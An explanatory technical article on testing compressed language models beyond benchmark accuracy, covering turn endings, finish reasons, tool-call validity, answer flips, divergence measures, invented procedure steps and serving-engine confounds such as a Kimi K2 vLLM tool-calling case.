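# Testing compressed language models beyond accuracy: stopping, schemas, tool calls, refusals and variation across seeds

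## Compression, text generation and what software expects of a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and storing them and reading them from memory accounts for much of the memory and time needed to run it. Model compression produces a version, the compressed model, that takes less memory and usually runs faster than the original model. Engineers compress a model by storing the weights in fewer bits, deleting some of them, factoring them into smaller matrices, or training a smaller network to imitate the large one.

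The usual evidence that compression has done no important damage is a benchmark score, and the scores often look excellent. In *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) cut the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model from 16 bits to 4, and its average on a set of academic benchmarks fell from 74.06 to 73.11. But besides right answers, a program that calls a model needs output that stops in the right place and arrives in a form the program can read. The way a model produces text explains how it could lose these abilities while its score hardly changes.

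### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens: words, word fragments, punctuation and a few special control symbols. At each step the network takes the whole token sequence so far and computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. The serving software, the program that runs the model and answers requests, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Under greedy choice, it always picks the token with the highest logit. In vLLM, an open-source serving engine, setting the temperature to zero selects greedy choice. Under sampling, the software draws a token at random from the probabilities, and a lower temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens. A seed is the number that starts the random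 generator (training and compression have their own seeds). The same seed should give the same draws, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes this as a best effort and does not guarantee determinism.

Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, so one changed choice can change the rest of the text. Kurtić and colleagues compared the outputs of the 4-bit 8B model and its original on identical prompts and found a word overlap of 0.58, where 1 is full overlap. It is also important to know how much of that difference would appear between two runs of the original.

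A chat template turns a conversation into a single token sequence. It joins the messages and any tool list, and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide shows two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B that use different control tokens, and warns that using the wrong ones makes such models drastically worse. Many templates also add tokens that open the model's reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message. If the compressed model is served with a slightly different template from the original model, a comparison of the two therefore measures the effect of the template as well as the compression.

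### How a turn ends

The generation loop needs a stopping condition. Usually this is the end token, a special token that models learn in training to produce when a reply is finished. Like any other token, it has a logit and is selected when that logit is the highest or when random sampling picks it. The caller can also set stop strings, which halt generation when they appear in the text, and a token cap, which ends the output at a fixed length even if it is incomplete. In vLLM's sampling settings the default cap is 16 tokens, which would ruin most comparisons if left unchanged.

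The serving software then reports a finish reason. The names vary across OpenAI's *Chat* reference, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* and AWS's *MessageStopEvent*.

| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end | `stop` | `end_turn` | `STOP` | `end_turn` |
| Stop string | `stop` | `stop_sequence` | `STOP` | `stop_sequence` |
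| Token cap | `length` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` | `max_tokens` |
| Tool call | `tool_calls` | `tool_use` | none listed | `tool_use` |
| Invalid tool call | none listed | none listed | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` | `malformed_tool_use` |
| Safety filter or refusal | `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY` and others | `content_filtered` and others |

A natural end means only that the model produced the end token, not that it completed the task. A premature stop, where the model produces the end token too early, has the same finish reason as a proper ending. Anthropic documents an extreme case in which a reply of two or three tokens with no content still reports `end_turn`. A refusal written as ordinary prose can also look like a natural end.

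The opposite failure is a runaway continuation, where the output continues past its proper end with repetition, needless reasoning or unrelated text. Such an output tends to stop at the token cap, but so does a good answer when the cap is too low. vLLM has a separate finish reason for repetition, which applies when the caller turns on its repetition detector.

### What compression does to the weights

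Most of the weights are in large matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by such a matrix and passes the result on.

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so many weights that used to differ become equal. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs), and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Some schemes also shrink the attention cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. Kurtić and colleagues note that simple rounding works poorly at 4 bits. Methods such as GPTQ therefore use sample text to adjust the weights and offset the error.

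Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix, which is flexible but hard for a graphics processor to exploit. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or blocks. A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, keeps two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern regular enough for modern hardware to speed up, but it can lower accuracy considerably. *Compression Trinity*, a doctoral thesis (Mozaffari, 2026), reports that the better of two 4-bit methods lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 54.61% to 53.63%, while the best of five 2:4 methods lowered it to 48.62% and saved less memory.

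Low-rank factorization replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. An *m* × *k* matrix *W* becomes *LR*, where *L* is *m* × *r*, *R* is *r* × *k*, and *r* is much smaller than *m* or *k*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights; with *r* = 512, *L* and *R* together hold a quarter as many. Any part of *W* that *LR* can't represent is lost, and some matrices don't factor well. Mozaffari mostly uses low-rank matrices as a small addition that repairs errors from pruning and quantization.

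Distillation trains a smaller student network to match the output probabilities or internal activations of a larger teacher. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so current work often prunes the original model first and then trains what remains with the original as teacher. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes this approach, and one of the models it tests is a Llama 3.1 8B cut to about half its size in this way. Distillation can introduce new behavior more easily than rounding can, since the student may learn from its training text when to end a reply or how to format one.

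### Rounding four weights to 4 bits

Here is the simplest kind of quantization on an invented example. Round-to-nearest takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into 2⁴ − 1 = 15 equal steps. The step size is the scale *s*. Each weight *x* becomes a whole number from 0 to 15:

*q* = round((*x* − min) / *s*), where *s* = (max − min) / 15

To use the weight, the software computes *q* × *s* + min. The four weights below range from −0.40 to 0.35, so *s* is 0.05. Suppose these weights produce the logit of the end token, and their inputs at this step are 1, −3, 4 and 2.

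| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight | Input | Original product | Restored product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.07 | 7 | −0.05 | −3 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 15 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Logit | | | | 0.99 | 0.85 |

No weight moved by more than 0.02, and the end-of-turn logit fell by 0.14. Whether this changes the output depends on the logits of the other tokens. If the runner-up is a comma with a logit of 0.90 in both models, the original's top-two margin, the gap between its first and second choices, is 0.09, which is smaller than the drop. Under greedy choice, the original ends its turn, while the compressed model writes a comma and continues. Under sampling at temperature 1, with only these two candidates, the chance of ending falls from 52% to 49%. If the comma's logit were 0.50, both models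 would end the turn under greedy choice.

Real layers have thousands of inputs, a group typically holds 128 weights, and many of the errors cancel. Engineers also often leave the final layer, which computes the logits, in 16 bits. The logits then shift because the layer's inputs have changed. Either way, small errors add up to a small shift, which matters when two candidate tokens have nearly equal logits.

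### One exchange between a program and a model

Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide works through a weather assistant. A user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the program sends the model this question with a list of tools, which are functions that the program can run. A JSON schema describes each tool. JSON is a text format for structured data, and a schema declares the fields, their types and their allowed values. One entry in the list, slightly shortened, could look like this:

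```json
{
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The model replies with a tool call, wrapped in markers and followed by an end token:

```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
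```

The model can't run the function itself. The program has to read the call, run the function, append the result (22, in the guide) to the conversation and ask the model to continue. Only then does the user get a sentence with the temperature in it. The program relies on quite a lot along the way:

1. The turn ends. The end token has to win just after the call. If it wins too early, the program receives half an object. If it loses, a valid call may run on into other text, perhaps an invented temperature.
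2. The text parses. One missing quotation mark can make the whole call unreadable. OpenAI warns developers that arguments may be invalid JSON or include parameters the schema never defined. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, prevents much of this.
3. The tool exists. A call to `get_temperature` parses perfectly well and matches no function on the list.
4. The arguments are right. "Paris, Texas" satisfies the schema. So does `fahrenheit`, although the guide's instructions tell the model to use the local unit.
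5. A permitted request gets an answer. A polite refusal to discuss the weather is well-formed text with a proper ending, and the program still has no call to run.
6. A repeat run behaves alike. If the same question leads to a tool call on Monday and to a guess on Tuesday, whoever maintains the program will have trouble even reproducing the fault.

A multiple-choice benchmark tests none of this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, the model outputs a single token for the answer letter. On several other benchmarks, the scorer compares the probabilities of ready-made options. Neither format requires the model to end its output or produce text that parses. Benchmarks with longer answers do catch some failures, because a solution that breaks off before the final number counts as wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish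 these failures from arithmetic errors.

### Absolute and relative invariants

A behavioural invariant is a property of a model's outputs that must survive compression, stated so that a test can show when it is broken. "Every tool call names a function on the list that the program sent" qualifies because a single call to an unlisted function would break it. "The model should still be good with tools" is too vague to test in this way.

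That last requirement is absolute: a tester can check it on the compressed model's output alone. "Every output must parse" is another. A relative invariant needs the original as well. It requires the compressed model to agree with the original on some decision, such as whether to call a tool, about as often as the original agrees with itself. Write *A*(O, C) for the share of prompts on which original and compressed model make the same decision, and *A*(O, O′) for the share on which two runs of the original do. The requirement is then

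*A*(O, C) ≥ *A*(O, O′) − *τ*

where *τ* is the tolerance, the largest worsening that the tester decided beforehand to accept. If the original matches itself on 97% of prompts and the tolerance is 2 points, a compressed model that matches it on 96% passes and one at 90% fails.

The comparison with a repeat run matters because even two runs of the original may not fully agree. In the rounding example, two sampled runs of the original agree on whether to end the turn only 50.1% of the time, and a run of the original agrees with a run of the compressed model 49.9% of the time, a difference too small for any sensible tolerance to separate. Under greedy decoding, the original always agrees with itself and never agrees with the compressed model. A relative invariant is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the decoding settings.

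Dutta and colleagues argue for judging compressed models mainly by their distance from the original, because compression is meant to produce a drop-in replacement, not a more capable model. They count flips, which they define as answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The argument is convincing up to a point, but closeness to the original is less useful when the original is itself flawed. If the original writes broken JSON once in 200 replies, a compressed model that does the same passes a relative test, and the program using it crashes as often as before. An absolute invariant requiring valid JSON would fail both models, which is more useful to whoever has to fix the crash. However, nobody can specify the one right response to every borderline request, and where that can't be done, the original's behaviour may be the only reference available.

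## Why equal accuracy can hide changed behaviour

A compressed model can match the original's benchmark score and still behave differently. Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel in the average, which testers can expose by comparing the two models question by question. Many benchmarks never require the model to stop or format anything, and stopping and formatting errors only appear when the models write full outputs. Some failures are so rare that they hardly move the mean, and finding them takes many well-chosen prompts.

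### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model gets 40 of those 700 wrong and 38 of the other 300 right.

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 38 | 262 | 300 |
| Total | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, from 70.0% to 69.8%, even though 78 answers, or 7.8% of the total, flip between right and wrong. The number of flips is 39 times the net change because most of them cancel out. Changes in refusals can cancel in the same way, when a compressed model refuses some requests that the original answered and answers some that it refused.

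The argument comes from Dutta and colleagues, who applied six quantization schemes to chat models of the Llama 2 and Yi families and compared answers on seven benchmarks. They summarise the accuracy changes as 0 to 2% and the flips as up to 13.6%. The 13.6% comes from an 8-bit version of Llama 2 7B whose MMLU accuracy fell by 2.36 points, which is outside that range, so accuracy did give some warning there. A better example is a Cohere model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. It scored 69.522% both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Under gentler compression, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, no more than 1.4% of any model's MMLU answers flipped in the study.

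The close balance between answers lost and answers gained is surprising, because on a four-option question a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has to change to the single right one. Most of the models also had more right answers than wrong ones before compression. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top-two margin, which is the difference in probability between the model's two most likely answer options. The small errors that compression adds can change the answer only when this margin is narrow, and wrong answers tend to have narrow margins. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

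One 4-bit version of that model is an example. The original answered 63.2% of the questions correctly, and the compressed model changed 5.0% of those answers, which lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. It also changed 13.2% of the wrong answers (4.9% of all questions). About half of these changed to the right option, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. That raised accuracy by 2.4 points, leaving a net loss of about 0.8 points.

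Perplexity, the other number that compression papers usually report, has the same weakness. It measures how well a model predicts a reference text and equals *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If compression raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, the average may not change. Dutta and colleagues demonstrated this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level they tried, but at the highest level, the share of the text's tokens that greedy decoding would have picked fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

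To test whether flips matter to users, the researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the grader. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions they examined most closely scored 7.06 and 7.02. When asked to begin every sentence with an A, the 4-bit model capitalised the second word of each sentence instead. These results suggest that flips matter, but an 8-bit version of the 13B model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. If the noise is that large, a drop of 0.4 is weak evidence. The researchers also concede that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the real task.

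Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Answers flip even without compression, because rounding errors differ between machines, software versions and batch sizes. A flip rate therefore means little without the noise floor, the difference between two runs of the original model. They also object to treating a drop of up to 2% as negligible. In their own test, they take only the questions on which the two models differ and count how many are losses. If the compressed model were no worse overall, losses and gains would be equally likely. In the table above, 40 of the 78 flips are losses. Chance alone would produce at least that many 46% of the time, so the table gives no evidence of a drop in accuracy. But when they quantized the attention cache and the attention computation of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, they found that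 a drop of just 0.79 points was far beyond chance (*p* = 0.000017).

Accuracy is more informative than its critics suggest if testers compare the original and compressed models question by question. But this paired test measures whether the model got worse, so a model that loses 200 right answers and gains 200 on other questions passes it. Someone replacing a model in a running product may care both whether it got worse and whether its answers changed.

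Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure called correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. It is 66.0% in the table. Accuracy alone does not determine correctness agreement. If each model scores 60%, the agreement can range from 20%, when they miss entirely different questions, to 60%, when they miss the same ones.

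The definition is useful, but the results need care. Rababah and colleagues treat one minus correctness agreement as the flip rate, which counts every question that both models got wrong as a flip. In the table, that would give 34% instead of 7.8%. Their highest agreement, 0.682 for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on science questions, becomes a "flip rate" of 31.8%, although the accuracies they report imply 15.4%. Even the lower figure is suspect, because Mistral's accuracy on this benchmark drops by ten points between the original and the 8-bit version and then stays flat down to 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B gains ten points at 8 bits. Perplexity also jumps between the original and 8-bit versions. Different test conditions for the original and quantized models seem a likelier cause than quantization. Their example of equal accuracy with little agreement is Vicuna, which scored 52% before and after compression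 on a benchmark with two options per question, but two models that are close to guessing will disagree a lot anyway.

### Scores that need no written answer

When a multiple-choice benchmark scores by likelihood, as *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes, the software runs the model over each candidate answer and picks the most probable one. In its basic form, the score of an option is

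score(option) = Σⱼ log *p*(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The benchmark scores only how a model ranks the options. Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.10. The compressed model gives them 0.006 and 0.001, because nearly all of its probability has moved to the end token. The benchmark marks both models correct. If the compressed model had to write its own answer, it would almost always stop without writing anything.

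Real damage is rarely this extreme, but *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them per token. The paper compares pruning, which deletes the least important experts, with merging, which combines them into the more important ones. With a quarter of the experts removed from a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the two compressed models scored within a point of each other on academic benchmarks. The researchers then ran both on 2,000 requests for each of five tasks at Hostinger, a web-hosting company. On the two tasks that require writing text, the pruned model kept 93.6% of the original model's quality and the merged one kept 62.5%.

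The merged model kept 97.7% on the three tasks with short, nearly fixed answers, so much of its decline appeared only in longer outputs. Across the compressed models that did significantly worse on email templates, about 90 to 95% of each loss came from outputs that failed a hard requirement, for example because the JSON didn't parse, the layout broke on a phone, or the text ran on. Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting, so different sample text might give somewhat different figures, but a 31-point gap is unlikely to disappear.

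*UniComp* points the same way over a wider range of methods. von Rad and colleagues divide each compressed model's score by the original's, so that 100% means nothing was lost. They then compare mostly multiple-choice knowledge tests with harder reasoning tests and with instruction following:

| Compressed Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 99.8% | 87.4% | 100.0% |
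| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 99.9% | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| Narrowed and distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95.1% | 61.4% | 44.7% |

The distilled model in the last row may look fine on knowledge tests, yet it follows instructions less than half as well as its original. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the format, because the reasoning tests are also harder. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice reasoning test, held up better than the others, which hints that format plays some part.

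von Rad and colleagues also checked whether models that keep their performance keep their safety, using scores that cover resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of harmful requests, among other things. Across 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between the two was −0.04, so performance gave no indication at all. For fairness and privacy the correlations were 0.36 and 0.33. With only 17 pairs from two original models, a moderate link could easily go undetected there. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics did follow performance, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Nobody should conclude that benchmark scores are uninformative about everything else, but for safety a tester has to look directly.

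### Failures too rare to move a mean

Suppose compression makes a model stop partway through one output in 500. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the model scores 70%, this would cut short about two outputs, one or two of which would otherwise have been correct. The score would fall by roughly 0.14 percentage points, but its standard error from the random choice of questions is 1.4 points, ten times as large. At the same rate, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day would return 200 broken outputs daily.

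A test may miss rarer failures entirely. If a failure affects one in 5,000 prompts, a run of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. This limits every test, including those that measure the right behaviour, and the practical solution is to choose prompts on which the failure is more common. If the one-in-500 failure occurs only in requests with long tool lists, and these make up 1% of the traffic, then one in five of them fails, and testing fifty would almost certainly reveal the problem.

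The score depends only on the final result, so some changes in behaviour don't affect it, however common they are. For example, an agent can make different tool calls and still get the same task score, and a correct answer still counts as correct if it is twice as long.

### From probabilities to changed tokens

Counting answer flips requires questions with known answers. A more general method compares the two models' probabilities at every token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, asks which measure of distance best predicts how many token choices change. Both models read the same fixed text, and at each position *t* the original assigns probabilities *pₜ* to the vocabulary and the compressed model *qₜ*. Over *T* positions:

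KL divergence = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *pₜ*(*v*) log(*pₜ*(*v*) / *qₜ*(*v*))

total variation = (1/*T*) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |*pₜ*(*v*) − *qₜ*(*v*)|

token flip rate = share of positions where the most likely token differs

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence weighs the changes by their ratios. Two invented positions with a vocabulary of three tokens show the difference:

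| Original | Compressed | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.003 | yes |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.013 | no |

In both rows, 0.04 of the probability has moved. KL divergence is four times as large in the second row, even though the choice stays the same there. Again, whether the choice changes depends on the top-two margin. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the margin. In the second row, the total variation would have to reach 0.455.

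Felicio measured 802 altered copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. The alterations included rounding, GPTQ, several kinds of pruning, removal of whole layers and random noise. The median ratio of the token flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means about three changed choices per hundred tokens, without fitting a constant. The proven bound would allow several times more flips, but the ratio is near one because compression errors disturb the logits much as random noise would. The rule did well in tests whose criteria Felicio fixed in advance. On a new collection of code, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, though for one model outside the original study it fell to 0.91 on code.

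KL divergence works well for ranking compressed versions of one model on one text, but comparing figures from different texts can mislead. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the shift in the logits, while the number of flips grows in proportion to the shift. If 100 tokens of ordinary prose each shift by 1 unit, the shifts add up to 100 and their mean square is 1. In a worked maths solution of the same length, 96 tokens might be near-certain and hardly move, while the other four shift by 5 units. The mean square is again 1, so the KL figures are about equal, but the shifts add up to only 20, so the prose would have about five times as many flips.

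Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, checking whether the model with more flips also had the larger distance. Across different models and texts, KL divergence put 10.8% of the pairs in the wrong order and total variation 1.3%. Within one model and text, KL got only 0.2% wrong. So a KL figure published in one report doesn't carry over to another. Anyone who can run both models on their own prompts can count the flips instead.

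The study compares the models only one token at a time. Both read a fixed text, so a changed choice never becomes input for the next step, and the study doesn't show whether the finished answer would have been worse. Felicio reports that two pruned versions of the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. The number of changed tokens indicates how much a model has changed, but which tokens changed matters at least as much.

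### Invented steps in a written procedure

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested whether a compressed model, asked to list the steps of a procedure, adds steps that don't belong to it. They wrote artificial operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depends on a condition. The prompt contained the right procedure and a distractor, and asked for the exact steps, once with the system in maintenance mode and once without. The main score counts listed steps that appear in the collection of procedures but not in the right one. Each compressed model answered 144 queries (24 procedures, two versions of the question and three seeds), and the researchers paired its answers with the original model's. For Qwen, they used only 12 procedures.

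They compared low-rank factorization with pruning and wanted to know whether the usual acceptance checks would catch the fault. The checks required a perplexity at most 1.15 times the original model's, an MMLU score within the margin of error, and similar internal outputs on random inputs.

| Original | Compression | Perplexity ratio | Extra invented steps per query (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
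| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.069 | +1.729 (1.076 to 2.424) |
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.201 | +2.931 (2.153 to 3.750) |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.146 (−0.375 to 0.035) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 1.089 | +0.056 (0.000 to 0.167) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.290 | +1.285 (0.743 to 1.882) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.069 (0.021 to 0.125) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.208 (0.042 to 0.375) |
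| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.000 (0 to 0) |

The most important result is in the first row, where a Mistral-7B that easily passes the perplexity limit lists 1.7 more foreign steps per query than its original, on procedures of about ten steps. The pruned control adds none. Kennedy and Kennedy describe the control as matched to the same perplexity, but its figure is 1.176, closer to the stronger low-rank version. If anything, the difference strengthens their case, because the pruned model predicts text worse and still keeps to the procedure.

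Only in the Mistral family does such a model pass the perplexity check and fail the test, so the broader claim that this happens in all three families doesn't hold up. The Qwen model's ratio of 1.17 is above the limit of 1.15, although Kennedy and Kennedy mark it as within the limit. On Llama, the only low-rank version that invents many steps has a ratio of 1.290, so the perplexity check would reject it. The word "invented" is also inexact, because the count includes steps copied from the distractor and excludes any that the model makes up in its own words. The fault may largely be that the model mixes up two procedures, which would still be a problem for anyone whose software carries out the list.

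The contrast between the two kinds of compression is better supported because it appears in all three families. Kennedy and Kennedy attribute it to the shape of the error. Low-rank factorization removes whole directions from a matrix, so its errors point in similar directions, while pruning scatters small errors across the weights. They use this difference to build a screen that needs no test data. The screen subtracts the compressed weights from the original ones to get an error matrix for each layer, then computes two statistics. The coherent fraction is the share of the squared error in the eight strongest directions, and the error rate is the squared error divided by the squared size of the weights. The screen rejects a model when the coherent fraction exceeds 0.007 and the error rate exceeds 0.01.

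The screen sorts all six Mistral and Llama models correctly. The gently compressed Llama passes because its error rate is only 0.0065, and the pruned Mistral passes because its coherent fraction is 0.0054. But the thresholds were based on these same six models, and it is easy to find two cut-offs that separate so few points. The coherent fractions are also close together, at 0.0079 to 0.0090 for low-rank models and 0.0054 and 0.0060 for pruned ones. The researchers found that sufficiently strong quantization also makes models fail the step test, and they don't claim that the screen works in that case. The screen is easy enough to try, but a model that passes it should still be run through the step test.

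### Evidence that good quantization changes little

The strongest counterevidence comes from Kurtić and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations. They quantized the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights in three formats. On an older set of academic benchmarks, the 8-bit models kept 99.75% of the original's average score and the 4-bit models kept 99.36%. On a harder set, every quantized model kept at least 96%.

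This is not just an artefact of likelihood scoring, because the models had to write out their answers on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of science questions. They also wrote code, where the 8-bit versions kept 99.9% of the original score and the 4-bit versions 98.9%. On 500 difficult chat prompts, the differences from the originals were within the margin of error. On reasoning benchmarks, with 20 sampled responses per question, quantized models kept more than 99% of the original score on average. At 4 bits, only the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, fell clearly behind, keeping 93.5%.

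Such results limit how often certain failures can occur. The 4-bit 8B model scored 82.9% on GSM8K, against the original's 82.8%. If it had broken off even one solution in twenty before the final number, its score would almost certainly have been noticeably lower. Its chat answers were worded quite differently from the original's, but they scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. These results are strong evidence against the view that ordinary 4-bit quantization wrecks a model.

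Kurtić and colleagues report only averages, though. They don't count flips on individual questions or measure premature stops, tool calls or refusals separately. Their results also don't cover pruning, low-rank factorization or distillation of the Llama models, which caused most of the damage in the other studies. The results support well-made quantization in particular. The team tuned its methods carefully and reports that this reduced an 8-bit 405B model's loss on the harder benchmarks to 0.7 points, from the ten found in earlier work. When von Rad and colleagues applied the same 4-bit method, GPTQ, to the same 8B model with default settings, its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 71.6%. The two teams prompted the model differently, so the settings may not explain the whole gap. But someone who downloads a file labelled "4-bit GPTQ" can't tell from the label which of these results to expect.

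## Setting up a fair comparison with the original model

A compressed model comes in a new file, often in a different format, and may run on a different serving engine. If its outputs differ from the original's, any of these changes could be the cause. In a fair comparison, only the weights differ between the two runs.

The other causes can affect scores far more than compression does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit models on five engines and a reference implementation, with greedy decoding and identical prompts. A 7-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Hugging Face's Transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. By comparison, 4-bit quantization lowered the score of Kurtić and colleagues' 8B model by about one point on average. Much of the gap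 between Transformers and Ollama arose because Ollama added a start token to the finished prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The three Qwen3 models in the study were much less sensitive, and their GSM8K scores stayed within 0.4 points across all engines.

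The test should use the exact file that will ship, on the serving setup that will run it. A good result for the same file on another engine is weak evidence of how the product will behave.

### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the model's official tool-calling results on vLLM. The engineer used Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a service and checks, among other things, whether the tool calls fit their schemas. Moonshot's two official services produced 1,286 and 1,301 valid calls and no invalid ones. The first run on vLLM produced 218 valid calls. About a thousand more responses ended naturally than on the official service, so the model was writing ordinary text where it should have called a tool.

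The engineer first took vLLM's handling of the template out of the process, by applying the chat template separately and sending the finished prompt to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant that vLLM was building the prompt wrongly. Further digging turned up three faults:

1. The generation prompt was missing. Kimi K2's template function has an option, `add_generation_prompt`, that adds the tokens opening the model's reply. The function accepted this option without declaring it by name, and vLLM, for security reasons, passes on only declared options. The prompt therefore ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text. The Kimi team fixed this by declaring the option.
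2. Empty content turned into a list. Some earlier messages in the conversations contained a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty string into a list holding one empty text item, and the template, which expected a string, printed the list into the prompt, brackets and all. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both forms.
3. The parser was too strict about call IDs. Kimi K2's format requires IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because earlier calls in the conversation had IDs in that style. vLLM's parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and discarded the whole call. The official service avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model reads them, and the Kimi team advises others to do the same.

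After the fixes, the model made 1,325 tool calls on vLLM, of which 1,007 were valid. Moonshot's published results from November 2025 give the same figures. Some of the 318 invalid calls named a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. The official service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet offer for these calls. The engineer doesn't break down the 318 by cause, but Moonshot's results for other services fit this explanation. Of 16 services, eight had more than 99% valid calls and six, including vLLM, had between 72% and 76%, which suggests that the difference comes from a feature that is either on or off.

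None of the three faults was in the weights, but if the engineer had compared a 4-bit Kimi K2 on vLLM with the official service, quantization would have seemed to cause the loss of five-sixths of the model's tool calls.

### What has to match

| What must match | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Token IDs sent to the model | Have each engine return the IDs it received, and compare the lists |
| Chat template | Compare the template text that each server has loaded |
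| End-token IDs | Read them in the configuration files, then check that short replies stop |
| Sampling settings | Set every one explicitly in both runs |
| Token cap | Use the same generous cap and count the outputs that reach it |
| Tool-call parser | Name it explicitly, and search the raw output for calls it missed |
| Constrained decoding | Switch it on or off for both models |
| Engine version | Use the same software image and record its version |

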